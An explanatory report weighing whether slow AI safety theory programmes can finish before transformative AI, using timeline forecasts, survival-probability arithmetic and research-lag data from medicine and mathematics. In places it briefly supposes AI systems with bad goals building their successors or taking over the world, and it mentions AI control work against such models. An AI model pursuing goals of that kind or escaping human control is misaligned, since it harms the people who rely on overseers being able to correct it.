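# Whether Slow AI Safety Research Can Pay Off Before Transformative AI Arrives

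## What the question asks and the terms it uses

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Some of it produces useful results within months, because researchers can test ideas on models that companies already sell. Other work, most of it theory, takes many years to become useful. Many forecasters now think that *transformative AI*, meaning AI able to change civilisation as a whole, could arrive before that work is ready to use. Researchers and funders therefore disagree about whether the slow work is still worth starting.

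Suppose a researcher plans a six-year theory programme. A forecaster she trusts gives even odds that within five years AI systems will do all the work of developing better AI without people, a milestone called the *full automation of AI R&D* (research and development). On those odds, she will more likely than not finish after the event she wanted to prepare for, and she has to decide whether to start anyway.

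Ryan Greenblatt, of the research organisation Redwood Research, made a forecast like this one when he told Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that he expects full automation of AI R&D around 2030 or 2031. Her choice depends on the value of success as well as the odds. A programme with a 45% chance of finishing in time is a good choice if success would be worth ten times what she could do otherwise, but a poor choice if it would be worth about the same.

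### Timelines and takeoff

A *timeline* is the time from now until a stated AI milestone. A careful forecaster has a probability distribution over dates, but people talk about their timelines as if they had one date in mind, which causes a lot of confusion.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues for this way of thinking in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. His best illustration is the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and is known for expecting AI soon. Kokotajlo has published a probability distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The distribution peaks in 2028, yet he gives only a 27% chance that such AI exists by then. His median is 2030, but planning only for that year would ignore most of his distribution, which runs from 2027 at the 10th percentile to some point after 2050 at the 90th.

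A decision about research should rest on the probability that the milestone arrives after the work is ready, not on the median arrival date. Two forecasters could both put their median at the start of 2031, while one gives a 90% chance that the milestone arrives by January 2033 and the other gives 60%. A programme that finishes in January 2033 would then have a 10% chance of being in time according to the first forecaster and a 40% chance according to the second.

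Each forecast also needs to state its milestone. Ord plans around transformative AI because he expects the changes it brings to disrupt any unfinished project. Full automation of AI R&D is a narrower event inside AI companies and could come first. A researcher who applies a probability for one to the other will misjudge the timing, possibly by years.

What happens after the milestone is a separate matter. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it, and it may last months or many years. Writers mark its ends in different places:

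- The philosopher Nick Bostrom measured from human-level AI to superintelligence. As *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts, he counted minutes to days as fast, months to years as moderate, and decades to centuries as slow.
- Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, published an analysis that asks how long AI will need to get from automating 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to automating all of them.
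- The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts timelines and takeoff together, with separate milestones for each. One of them is the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates coding. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the project estimates 1.5 years from there to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, if no regulation slows the companies down.

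Even with the same timeline, the length of takeoff can determine whether late work is useful. Suppose AI systems take over all AI R&D in 2031. A theory finished in 2033 could still help people decide how to build the most powerful systems if takeoff lasts a decade, but it would come after those decisions if takeoff lasts eighteen months.

Subtracting one median date from another overstates the length of takeoff. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt forecasts AI R&D parity, the point at which a leading AI company would do better to fire all its human researchers than to go back to the AI of 2020. His median dates for parity and for AI that dominates top experts are about 3.5 years apart, but his median for the time between the two events is only about 1.75 years.

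The gap follows from the long right tails of such distributions, though it can look like a mistake. For example, if two steps happen one after the other, and each independently has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten, the median for each step is one year. But both steps take one year only 36% of the time, so the median for the pair is eleven years. Subtracting the first step's median from the pair's gives ten years for the second step, which has a 60% chance of taking only one.

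Greenblatt adds that shorter timelines tend to go with faster takeoffs. This is especially bad for slow research because when the milestone arrives early, there is also the least time after it for a late result to help.

### What makes research slow

A *slow research programme* is one that, at human pace, yields nothing usable for about five years or more. Its *payoff lag* is the time from the start to the first usable result.

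The standard example is *agent foundations*, theoretical research on what goals, decisions and agency are. Its supporters hope it will provide a basis for designing safe AI. Alex Altair, who took it up independently in 2022, sets out his plans in *My research agenda in agent foundations*. He hopes for a mathematical account of agents that would let people answer questions about AI as Newton's *Principia* let them answer questions about moving bodies. One of his questions is how to tell whether a machine-learning system contains an optimiser, roughly a process that steers the world towards particular outcomes. An answer could help people test the safety of real systems, but nobody has one because researchers have not yet agreed on what the basic terms mean.

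Altair distrusted time estimates for this kind of work and offered one only by comparison with a PhD. He expected no notable results in the first year or two, something fit for a paper by the end of the third, and a substantial body of results, though possibly negative ones, by the end of the sixth.

Other safety researchers work on present models. *Interpretability* researchers try to understand what happens inside a model, and *AI control* researchers look for ways to keep a model from doing damage even if its goals are bad. Nesov (2025) observes in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that such work is more plausibly useful in the short term than agent foundations. A researcher can try an idea on a model and learn within days that it was wrong. Altair has no comparable way to test his ideas, and he says that if he ran experiments now, he would be doing it for appearances.

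Readers of Altair's agenda asked him how anyone would know whether he was making real progress. One reader replied with the example of Einstein, who sensed something odd about light at sixteen but had nothing fit to publish on it until about ten years later. The reader worried that pressure for quick feedback would push researchers towards whatever is easy to check. The worry is fair, but people remember Einstein's case because he succeeded. In year three, a funder may struggle to tell a programme on course for a great result from one that is making no progress.

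Another difficulty, besides lack of feedback, is that some research consists of *serial work*, whose steps must follow one another, so hiring more people does not shorten it. Nate Soares illustrates this with invented numbers in *a note about differential technological development*. In his example, making an AI with human-level general ability safe takes 1,000 person-years. 900 of them divide into five-year pieces, so 180 people can finish them in five years. The other 100 come in four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people are available. The project can finish in time if the AI is 26 years away, but it fails if the AI is 24 years away, even if the other 900 person-years of work are done.

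A commenter objected that Soares drew his examples from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial, while engineering can speed up enormously, as it does in wartime. The reply was that alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals its developents intend) was not yet ready to hand to engineers, because somebody has to invent the framework before a thousand people can build on it. Both points seem right, and together they suggest that the slow part is mostly inventing concepts. Interpretability has some of this slowness too, since somebody first has to work out a good way to interpret a given kind of model, so it differs from agent foundations in degree.

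Developing researchers and research communities also takes time. Ord's list of projects that pay off only after some years includes completing a PhD, training promising students and founding a research field. When Ord first met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, he did not know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance". The field now has hundreds of practitioners. Oscar Delaney argues in *What timelines to act on* that nobody can rush to build a community at the end, once the need for it is obvious. Soares suspects that theoretical progress sometimes requires a new generation that grows up with the half-right version of an idea and is young enough to replace it.

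### A six-year programme in numbers

For example, a theory programme that starts in January 2027 and produces a usable method in January 2033 has a payoff lag of six years. The researcher could instead build a monitoring tool for today's models, which would be useful whenever the milestone comes. We assign this fast alternative a value of 1.

If the theory programme finishes before the milestone, it is worth *M*. This is an average over how the research might turn out, including the chance that the six years end on time with nothing to show. If the milestone comes first, the programme is worth 0. The *survival probability*, *S*, is the probability that the milestone has not arrived by the time the programme finishes. The expected value of the slow programme is then

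M × S + 0 × (1 − S) = M × S.

The slow programme is worth as much as the fast one when M × S = 1, or M = 1/S. This value of M is the *break-even ratio*, which is how many times more valuable the slow programme must be, if it finishes in time, to match a fast alternative that always succeeds.

| Survival probability (S) | Break-even ratio (1/S) | Expected value of the slow programme if M = 3 |
|---|---|---|
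| 80% | 1.25 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.5 |
| 20% | 5 | 0.6 |

Ord made this calculation when he considered writing another book. He estimates that a book needs about five years to have real impact, and that transformative AI has about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time. He therefore values the book at 80% of what he otherwise would, a reduction he considers small.

The break-even ratio rises faster as S gets smaller. When S falls from 80% to 70%, the ratio goes from 1.25 to about 1.4, but when S falls from 20% to 10%, it goes from 5 to 10. A small difference in S can therefore cause sharp disagreement about slow research between people who think AI will probably come soon, but it matters little between people who think AI will probably come late.

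The forecaster above gives even odds of arrival within five years of January 2027. The programme needs six years, so S is at or below 50%. If the chance of arrival is the same each year, it is about 13%, S is about 44% and the break-even ratio is about 2.3. If the research then runs two years late, S drops to about 33% and the ratio rises to 3. An error in the payoff lag can matter as much as an error in the forecast, and Altair's reluctance to give time estimates suggests that researchers in this field do not know the lag well.

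Ord thinks a person's best option is quite often several times better than their second best, so ratios of 2 or 3 may be realistic. An M of 3 does not seem unreasonable for someone with a talent for theory and no great gift for engineering. It would justify the programme at S = 50% but not at S = 20%. But M is a guess about the value of a theory that nobody has yet, and a researcher who wants to do the work can easily guess high.

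The arithmetic also rests on three assumptions. One is that unfinished work is worth nothing. If the milestone arrives in the programme's fifth year, the formula assigns those five years a value of zero. Nesov disputes this, arguing that AI systems could continue the work.

Another assumption is that every period matters equally, so that the fast alternative does the same good whether AI comes early or late. William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), treat this as a separate question, distinguishing the probability of a timeline from its *leverage*, which is how much good a unit of work does if that timeline is correct.

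The formula also needs a forecast whose probabilities deserve trust. Informed people draw opposite conclusions from the evidence of late 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes an investigation at the AI company Anthropic as a sign that AI is already speeding up its own development about twofold. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI is far behind the influential forecasts on real research tasks. A researcher who switched from one view to the other could easily move S from 20% to 80%, which would reduce the M that the theory programme needs from 5 to 1.25.

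## Forecasts of when transformative AI arrives and how many years they leave

The newest forecasts date from November 2026. They followed an investigation by METR, which measures AI capabilities, into how much Anthropic's models speed up the company's research. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that METR estimated Anthropic's AI is improving about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI.

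Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised the AI Futures Project's forecast dates on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They calculate from METR's figures that AI now makes progress 1.7 times faster than it would otherwise be. All the forecasters think a Superhuman AI Researcher will more likely than not arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI, which is close to full automation of AI R&D. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks arrives before 2028. Both forecasts assume no large, deliberate slowdown in development.

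Mowshowitz changed his forecast less in response to the same evidence. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a possibility.

Ryan Greenblatt's published odds are older, from March 2026. He gave full automation of AI R&D a 25% chance by September 2028 and a 50% chance by March 2031. He had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so METR's estimate may have shortened his timelines too.

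*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading companies expect AI agents to develop their own successors between 2027 and 2028, with no human directing or reviewing the work. OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher is March 2028 (*Research acceleration*, 2026). Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely and explains why in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*

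Other groups expect to wait longer. In July 2026, the median forecast among about 1,900 forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts and superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert expects AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Both dates assume that it arrives before 2100.

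Toby Ord's median forecast is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. He is forecasting AI that could take over the world if its goals were bad and that at least doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. He repeated the 2038 median to the podcast host Rob Wiblin in July 2026 and added that he could not rule out arrival within nine months.

### Why the methods give different dates

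Forecasters who extrapolate a trend choose something measurable, guess what level of it corresponds to the milestone, and work out when the trend gets there. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, did this in August for the Automated Coder. Their preferred measure is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. If uplift is *u* today, the milestone needs an uplift of *U*, and the quantity (uplift − 1) doubles every *d* months, the wait in months is

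d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1)).

AI Futures Project gives Kokotajlo's median guesses as *u* = 2, *U* = 20 and *d* = 5. The wait is then 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which ends in May 2028.

The result depends heavily on *u*, which nobody knows well. Anthropic's staff, surveyed in April, estimated their own uplift at about 4 on average, which would bring the date forward to autumn 2027. A METR study measured between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thinks these figures are too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, and it would move the date to spring 2030. The formula therefore gives dates up to two and a half years apart depending on *u*, even if growth is exponential.

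Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead also extrapolated from AI companies' revenue and from METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks an AI can complete by how long they take humans. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date, and became somewhat more confident. But their agreement is weaker evidence because he had guessed the parameters for all three, and the group acknowledges that its members may have unconsciously favoured parameters that confirmed their existing views.

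In November the group's methods placed the Superhuman AI Researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028:

- Extending the recent trend in *research taste*, meaning judgement about which experiments are worth running, gives July or September 2027.
- Extending the share of Anthropic's R&D tasks at each level of automation gives late 2027.
- Extending the speed-up that staff report for themselves gives mid-2028.
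- Taking the group's full model and keeping only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate gives a median of February 2027. Requiring those futures also to match a slower pace in May 2026 makes it later.

Much of the data comes from a single company, and the group published quickly, warning that the modelling might contain errors.

Naam doubts that this is the right trend to use. Benchmarks mostly contain tasks that a machine can grade, so they favour clean problems over the messy ones researchers usually work on. According to his figures, the length of real tasks that AI completes with 80% success inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. He acknowledges that he uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not released comparable figures, whereas METR's investigation did cover Anthropic. Naam and METR could each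 be right about the company they studied, and a forecaster would then have to decide which company is more representative of the whole field.

Surveys don't depend on one person's parameters, but their results depend on how the questions are worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers by Katja Grace and her colleagues. The median estimate was 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Companies would need time to adopt the machines, but 69 years is a very long time for that, so the respondents probably did not hold one consistent picture of the future. Even for a single milestone, framing the question differently moved the estimates by ten to fifteen years.

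Forecasters often start from a model's results and then adjust them. In August, Brendan Halstead's results from the model were a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and a nearly 90% chance by January 2035. He thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Eli Lifland also chose later dates than the model's, to allow for unnoticed mistakes. He had some reason to trust this adjustment, because his median for a similar milestone had been 2030 when the group's earlier model gave December 2028, and in August he thought 2030 looked more accurate.

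Such corrections can be hard to explain to others and can be unstable. In a discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one commenter placed his views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. When he looked at his numbers more closely, he found he was close to Lifland on both milestones, and he remarked that his views "aren't that stable on reflection".

A company's forecast warrants more caution because it is partly a goal. The people who announce it also direct the staff and computing power that could make it come true, and they have investors to impress. Greenblatt gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but wishes it had defined the prediction more precisely and said what to expect before the predicted date.

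### How earlier forecasts have fared

Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved both later and earlier. A few years ago his median for AI able to replace people in 99% of remote jobs was 2027, which gave the scenario *AI 2027* its name. In January 2026, *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, from the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, relayed a report in *The Guardian* that his team had moved its forecasts for autonomous coding to the early 2030s and for superintelligence to 2034. By April, his own median for the Automated Coder had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. In November he and his colleagues forecast that the Superhuman AI Researcher, which is harder to build than the Automated Coder, would arrive in 2027.

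The latest revision also showed that an earlier prediction had apparently failed. In August, the model's probability that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November was below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group. If METR's estimate of that speedup is right, either something unlikely happened or the model was wrong. Lifland and colleagues examined several explanations but could not settle on one.

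When recent forecasts have been wrong, they have mostly underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with about 18 months of results. It found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts did somewhat better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd himself forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

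Over a thousand AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 did much worse. Their median date for AI solving an open mathematical problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians have not yet formally validated the result.

According to Todd, company leaders were the main group whose forecasts were too optimistic, and only slightly. Allowing six to eighteen months for what they predicted within six would have worked well. Nobody has shown that the same correction, up to three times the forecast period, works for longer forecasts. If it did, OpenAI's target of March 2028, which is 18 months away in September 2026, would become a range from March 2028 to March 2031. The six-year programme that starts in January 2027 would still finish nearly two years too late.

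These results justify taking early dates seriously, but they do not establish when AI will automate research. Todd scored short-term forecasts of quantities such as benchmark scores and revenue. No forecast of AGI's arrival has yet been confirmed, so nobody has a track record of predicting the date a slow research programme depends on. AI has done better on tests than forecasters expected, but most of them correctly predicted that it would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Forecasters who disagree about the 2030s disagree partly about how long this gap between test results and economic effects can last.

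### Which milestone sets the deadline

The forecasts range from 2027 to 2116 partly because they are for different events. A person could, without contradiction, expect AI to take over AI research in 2028, outdo top experts in every cognitive task in 2030, transform the world in 2035, and take over all paid work much later.

Ord told Wiblin one reason these dates might be far apart. He compares a newly trained superintelligent system to an extraordinarily bright graduate, because it would still lack the experience that senior jobs require. Some of that experience comes only from events that have not happened yet. He guesses that reaching senior-level performance would take another six months to twenty years, depending on the job.

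A safety researcher has to decide which of these events would make her work too late. Ord calls his milestone the "deadline for alignment" because AI that could take over the world must already have acceptable goals. Lifland and colleagues see danger earlier, when a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives. They think companies are not on track to align one, and that using one with bad goals to build its successors would leave people in an extremely bad position. On this view, a theory meant to shape the systems that take over AI research must be ready before those systems do so, possibly long before Ord's 2038. Work on a theory for designing superintelligence might have more time.

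Definitions do not explain all of the disagreement. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil all forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of remote jobs, and their medians were far apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* concludes that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often disagree sharply about timelines. The AI Futures Project is an example. In the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, a reader pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts had not converged, even though less than two and a half years remained until Kokotajlo's median. Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning.

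### Survival probabilities

The table shows the probability, based on each forecast, that work starting in January 2027 and taking 2, 6, 10 or 20 years will finish before transformative AI arrives. Where a forecaster gave a probability only for a date close to the finish date, the table shows the bound it implies. A blank means the forecast contains nothing useful for that date.

| Forecast | Milestone | 2 years (Jan 2029) | 6 years (Jan 2033) | 10 years (Jan 2037) | 20 years (Jan 2047) |
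|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | under 50% | | | |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated Coder | over 40% | 20–40% | under 20% | |
| Greenblatt, March 2026 | Full automation of AI R&D | just under 75% | under 50% | | |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 72% | 37% | 24% | over 10% |
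| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | over 50% | just under 50% | | |
| Ord, 2026 | Transformative AI | about 90% | 50–80% | over 50% | 10–50% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | AGI | | | | about 60% or more |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better than humans at every task | | | | about 50% |

The Forecasting Research Institute figure, a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, is a rough estimate. It combines the panel's 80% chance of AGI before 2100 with the experts' median of 2050.

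Kokotajlo's row is the fullest because Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, divides his distribution by US presidential terms, which happen to end in January 2029, 2033 and 2037. Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance that the milestone arrives in the present term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after, and 24% later still. For the six-year theory programme,

S = 100% − 28% − 35% = 37%,

and the break-even ratio is 1/0.37, or about 2.7. At *M* = 3, the programme is slightly better than the fast alternative.

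She will start the programme only if the milestone has not arrived by January 2027, and Kokotajlo gave up to about a 10% chance that it would arrive by then. Excluding those cases raises S to at most 37/90, or 41%, and lowers the break-even ratio to about 2.4, which strengthens the case for the programme.

This distribution predates the November update, which calls for a larger correction in the other direction. Suppose the chance of the milestone arriving before 2028 is now between 35% and 65%, and assume, in the programme's favour, that it does not arrive during 2028. S in January 2029 is then also between 35% and 65%. In Kokotajlo's old distribution, about half of the futures without such AI in January 2029 still lacked it in January 2033. If that proportion holds, S for the programme falls to between 18% and 33%, and the break-even ratio rises to between 3.0 and 5.6. At *M* = 3, the programme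 would at best match the fast alternative. It was worth starting under the spring forecast, but probably is not under the autumn one unless *M* is higher or governments and companies slow development.

Ord's distribution still supports it comfortably. He gives an 80% chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by early 2031, five years after he wrote, and a 50% chance that it will not have arrived by 2038. If the yearly chance of arrival is constant between those dates, S in January 2033 is about 71% and the break-even ratio is about 1.4.

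### Ord's case for broad timelines

Ord argues that people should spread their probability over a wide range of dates instead of choosing between short and long timelines. His first reason is that well-informed people disagree. Anyone with a narrow range has to assume that some equally capable people are almost certainly wrong, but in such disagreements the other side turns out to be right about half the time. His second reason is that many of these people, including Kokotajlo, have wide ranges themselves.

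Ord concludes from this that people working on the transition to advanced AI probably undervalue projects that need five years or more. He made this mistake himself after *The Precipice*, his book on existential risks, when he thought he had no time to write another. He later estimated that the risk of finishing too late reduces a book's value by only about a fifth. He guesses that when a person's best option before considering AI timelines takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for them.

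His argument for breadth is a strong one against planning for one particular year. It gives less support to slow research, because a distribution can be broad and still put most of its probability early. Kokotajlo's and Ord's distributions were both broad, yet the six-year programme's survival probability was 37% on Kokotajlo's and about 71% on Ord's. Kokotajlo's median was 2030, so on his distribution a book that needed until early 2031 would lose more than half its value. The loss is small on Ord's distribution because he estimates a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives within five years.

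Ord's guess about half the cases also depends on the forecast used. With his probabilities, a project that takes five years must be at least 1.25 times as good as the best quick alternative, and one that takes ten must be about 1.7 times as good. If people's best options are as far ahead of the alternatives as he thinks, plenty of slow projects could meet these thresholds. With Kokotajlo's earlier probabilities, the thresholds rise to just over 2 for five years and nearly 4 for ten, so fewer projects would meet them. Ord has no data on how often people's options differ by these amounts. He also notes that AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, which makes direct work today more valuable and sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing late.

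Expert disagreement justifies some breadth in a forecast, but how much depends on whose views deserve weight. Ord suggests that averaging the distributions of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil would be reasonable. An average changes less when one forecaster changes their mind. For example, giving Kokotajlo's and Ord's earlier numbers equal weight produces an S of 54% for the six-year programme. If Kokotajlo's figure then drops from 37% to 25%, the average drops only to 48%, and the break-even ratio rises from about 1.9 to 2.1.

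This stability is useful only if the weights are still right. A forecaster should get more weight when new evidence shows that he understood the situation better, and Todd's comparison suggests that people who expected fast progress have recently earned more weight. But they earned it on short-term forecasts, and Kokotajlo's group was moving its dates later less than a year ago. This record makes it hard to justify ignoring either Ord or Kokotajlo.

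One problem with deferring to forecasters is that they influence one another. Kokotajlo lengthened his estimate of the doubling time for coding uplift partly because he respects Lifland's and Greenblatt's opinions. A reader who averages all three forecasts therefore counts some of the same opinions twice. Greenblatt tries to prevent this by publishing numbers close to what he would believe without deferring to anyone. He says deferring would make his distribution a bit wider and its median later, but would make little difference to what he does.

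Ord adds that if the timeline is long, the work will be used in a different world from today's. Nine years before he wrote, there were no large language models, and nine years from now the leading companies and main technologies may be different too. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2035 should therefore care less about methods that fit only today's systems. General theory has an advantage over a slow project on current models because it may still apply to whatever people build next. But it has to be general in the right way, and the researcher will not know whether it is until she sees those systems.

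## How long research programmes have taken and how some changed course

The six years in the researcher's plan are her own estimate. If theory programmes usually take ten years, or seventeen, she is much less likely to finish before transformative AI arrives than she thinks, whichever AI forecast she uses. AI safety is a young field with few finished theory programmes to compare hers with, so the best measurements come from medicine, patents and mathematics.

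### Where the clock starts and stops

People often say that medical research takes 17 years to reach patients. In *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011) traced this figure to its sources and found 23 papers that measured some delay in health research. Three of them reported 17 years, but each measured a different interval.

Balas and Boren estimated the full time from original research to use in practice by adding up other people's figures for separate stages. One of those figures was actually a range of 6 to 13 years, and using the full range gives a total of 17 to 23 years. Grant and his colleagues started with recent papers on five advances in newborn care and traced the citations back through four generations of papers. Three of the advances had taken 17 years, one 13 and another 21. Wratschko gave 17 years as the upper limit for getting a drug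 from discovery to market, and 12 as the average.

Other studies in the review vary even more:

| Subject | Clock starts | Clock stops | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufactured products, including drugs | Academic research | On the market | 7 |
| Drugs | Discovery of the drug | On the market | 10–17 |
| Drugs | Science that made the drug possible | On the market | 11–67, average 28 |
| Medical research that became highly cited | First description | Highly cited paper | 14–44 for the middle half |
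| Electrocardiogram | First publication | Clinical advance | 306 |

For drugs, the average time more than doubles when measured from the underlying science. That earlier starting point is the better comparison for agent foundations, where researchers have yet to agree on what the basic terms mean. It also has the least evidence, and Morris and colleagues struggled to find any measurements of basic research or of its first step towards a product. They suspect that studies keep finding an average of 17 years partly because citation indexes and people's memories do not go back far enough to measure longer lags, which lowers the averages.

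US drugs spent about eight years between the start of clinical testing and approval. Theoretical research avoids this delay because a theorem needs no clinical trial, although an AI company would still want evidence before building a system on it. *How long does biomedical research take* notes that few researchers have studied which stages cause most of the delay in medicine.

Some stages of research are far easier to shorten than others. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application*, written during the pandemic, discusses how the lag from laboratory to patient might fall from 17 years to 17 months or less. In an emergency, funders can pay at once and regulators can review results as they come in, which removes a lot of waiting. Neither helps much with the serial work that Soares describes, where one person has to have an idea before the next can build on it.

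Lags are much shorter when measured only up to a patent. Science|Business' *Basic research takes an average of 3.7 years to be cited* (2023) reports a European Research Council study that found an average of 3.7 years between a scientific paper and the first patent applications that cite it. For clean energy, *Tracing the Linkages Between Scientific Research and Energy Innovations* puts the average lag between findings and the patents that use them at about eight years, up from about five in the 1980s. But a patent can come long before a working product, and many patents never lead to one. In AI safety, the equivalent of a patent might be a paper that proposes a method years before any company uses it.

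Even a well-measured average lag is a poor guide to a project's chance of finishing in time. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI R&D is fully automated within five years, with the same chance each year until it happens. A project that takes 28 years, the average lag for a drug, then has a 2% chance of finishing before automation. One that takes 11 years, like the quickest drug in the same study, has a 22% chance. The value of funding research with such long and variable lags therefore comes mainly from the chance that it finishes unusually quickly.

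Morris and colleagues criticise the preference for averages for a similar reason, saying that it "blindfolds" investment decisions. They also describe a calculation that shows how much delay reduces the return on research even without a deadline. British research on cardiovascular disease produced health benefits equivalent to a return of 9% a year, assuming a lag of 17 years. With a lag of 10 years the return would have been 13%, and with 25 years it would have been 6%. The formula M × S leaves out this reduction unless the researcher allows for it when she estimates *M*.

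### Programmes that never pay off

Most of these studies start from a success, such as a drug on sale or a famous paper, and work backwards. They can measure how long successful research took, but not how much other research began at the same time and led nowhere.

A European Research Council study covered 6,671 projects that received funding between 2007 and 2016, and patent applications had cited work from only 40% of them. Some of the other 60% will be cited eventually, because applicants sometimes pick up a paper ten or twelve years after publication. Those late citations will lengthen the average delay before citation, but the average will always leave out projects that are never cited.

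Researchers can avoid this by following every project from the start. Stern and Simes, whose work Morris and colleagues include, followed studies that an Australian hospital's ethics committee approved between 1979 and 1981. Studies with positive results typically took 3.9 to 5.7 years to reach publication. For those with negative or inconclusive results, the range began at 6.9 years and had no upper end, presumably because many were still unpublished when the researchers checked in 1992. Altair warned that his six-year agenda might produce mostly negative results, which could save other theorists from the same dead end only if somebody publishes them.

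Toby Ord's examples of slow projects also come from successes. In Forethought's essay, he describes how he and William MacAskill in 2009 founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to effective charities. Seventeen years later, more than 10,000 people had joined, and Ord thinks their combined impact is thousands of times what he would have had alone. This is good evidence that a slow project can be worth vastly more than a quick one, but it doesn't show how often that happens, since people whose organisations closed after three years have less reason to write about them.

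The researcher needs to include failure in *M*. Suppose she borrows the 40% figure, purely as an illustration, for her chance of producing something usable. If a success is worth *V* times the fast alternative and a failure is worth nothing, then M = 0.4 × V. To break even, she needs

V = 1/(0.4 × S).

Ord's forecast gave an S of about 71%, so a success would have to be worth 3.5 times as much as the fast alternative. Kokotajlo's earlier forecast gave an S of 37%, which raises that to 6.8 times. The break-even ratios for *M* were 1.4 and 2.7, so a researcher who guesses *M* by thinking of famous successes could easily start a programme that is not worth it. Her monitoring tool might fail too, but she would probably find out within months and could try something else.

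### How long mathematical conjectures stay open

Mathematics is closer to agent foundations than medicine is, and it has a useful list of open problems. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes data that the research group AI Impacts collected from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated in 2020. The group recorded when mathematicians proposed each conjecture and when, if ever, they resolved it. It then used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method for survival data that includes conjectures that are still open in the calculation.

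The results fit an exponential curve on which half the conjectures are still open 117 years after someone poses them. On this curve, a conjecture has about a 3.5% chance of being resolved within six years and an 11% chance within twenty.

An exponential curve also implies that a conjecture open for fifty years has the same chance of being resolved next year as one posed yesterday. If theory programmes behaved like this, a funder could learn nothing about the remaining time from knowing that three years had passed.

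The data have biases in opposite directions. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, which would make the half-life look too short. But a conjecture can also become famous because it is hard, which would make the half-life look too long. Bergal suggests using the half-life as a starting point for open theoretical problems in AI, to the extent that they resemble problems in mathematics.

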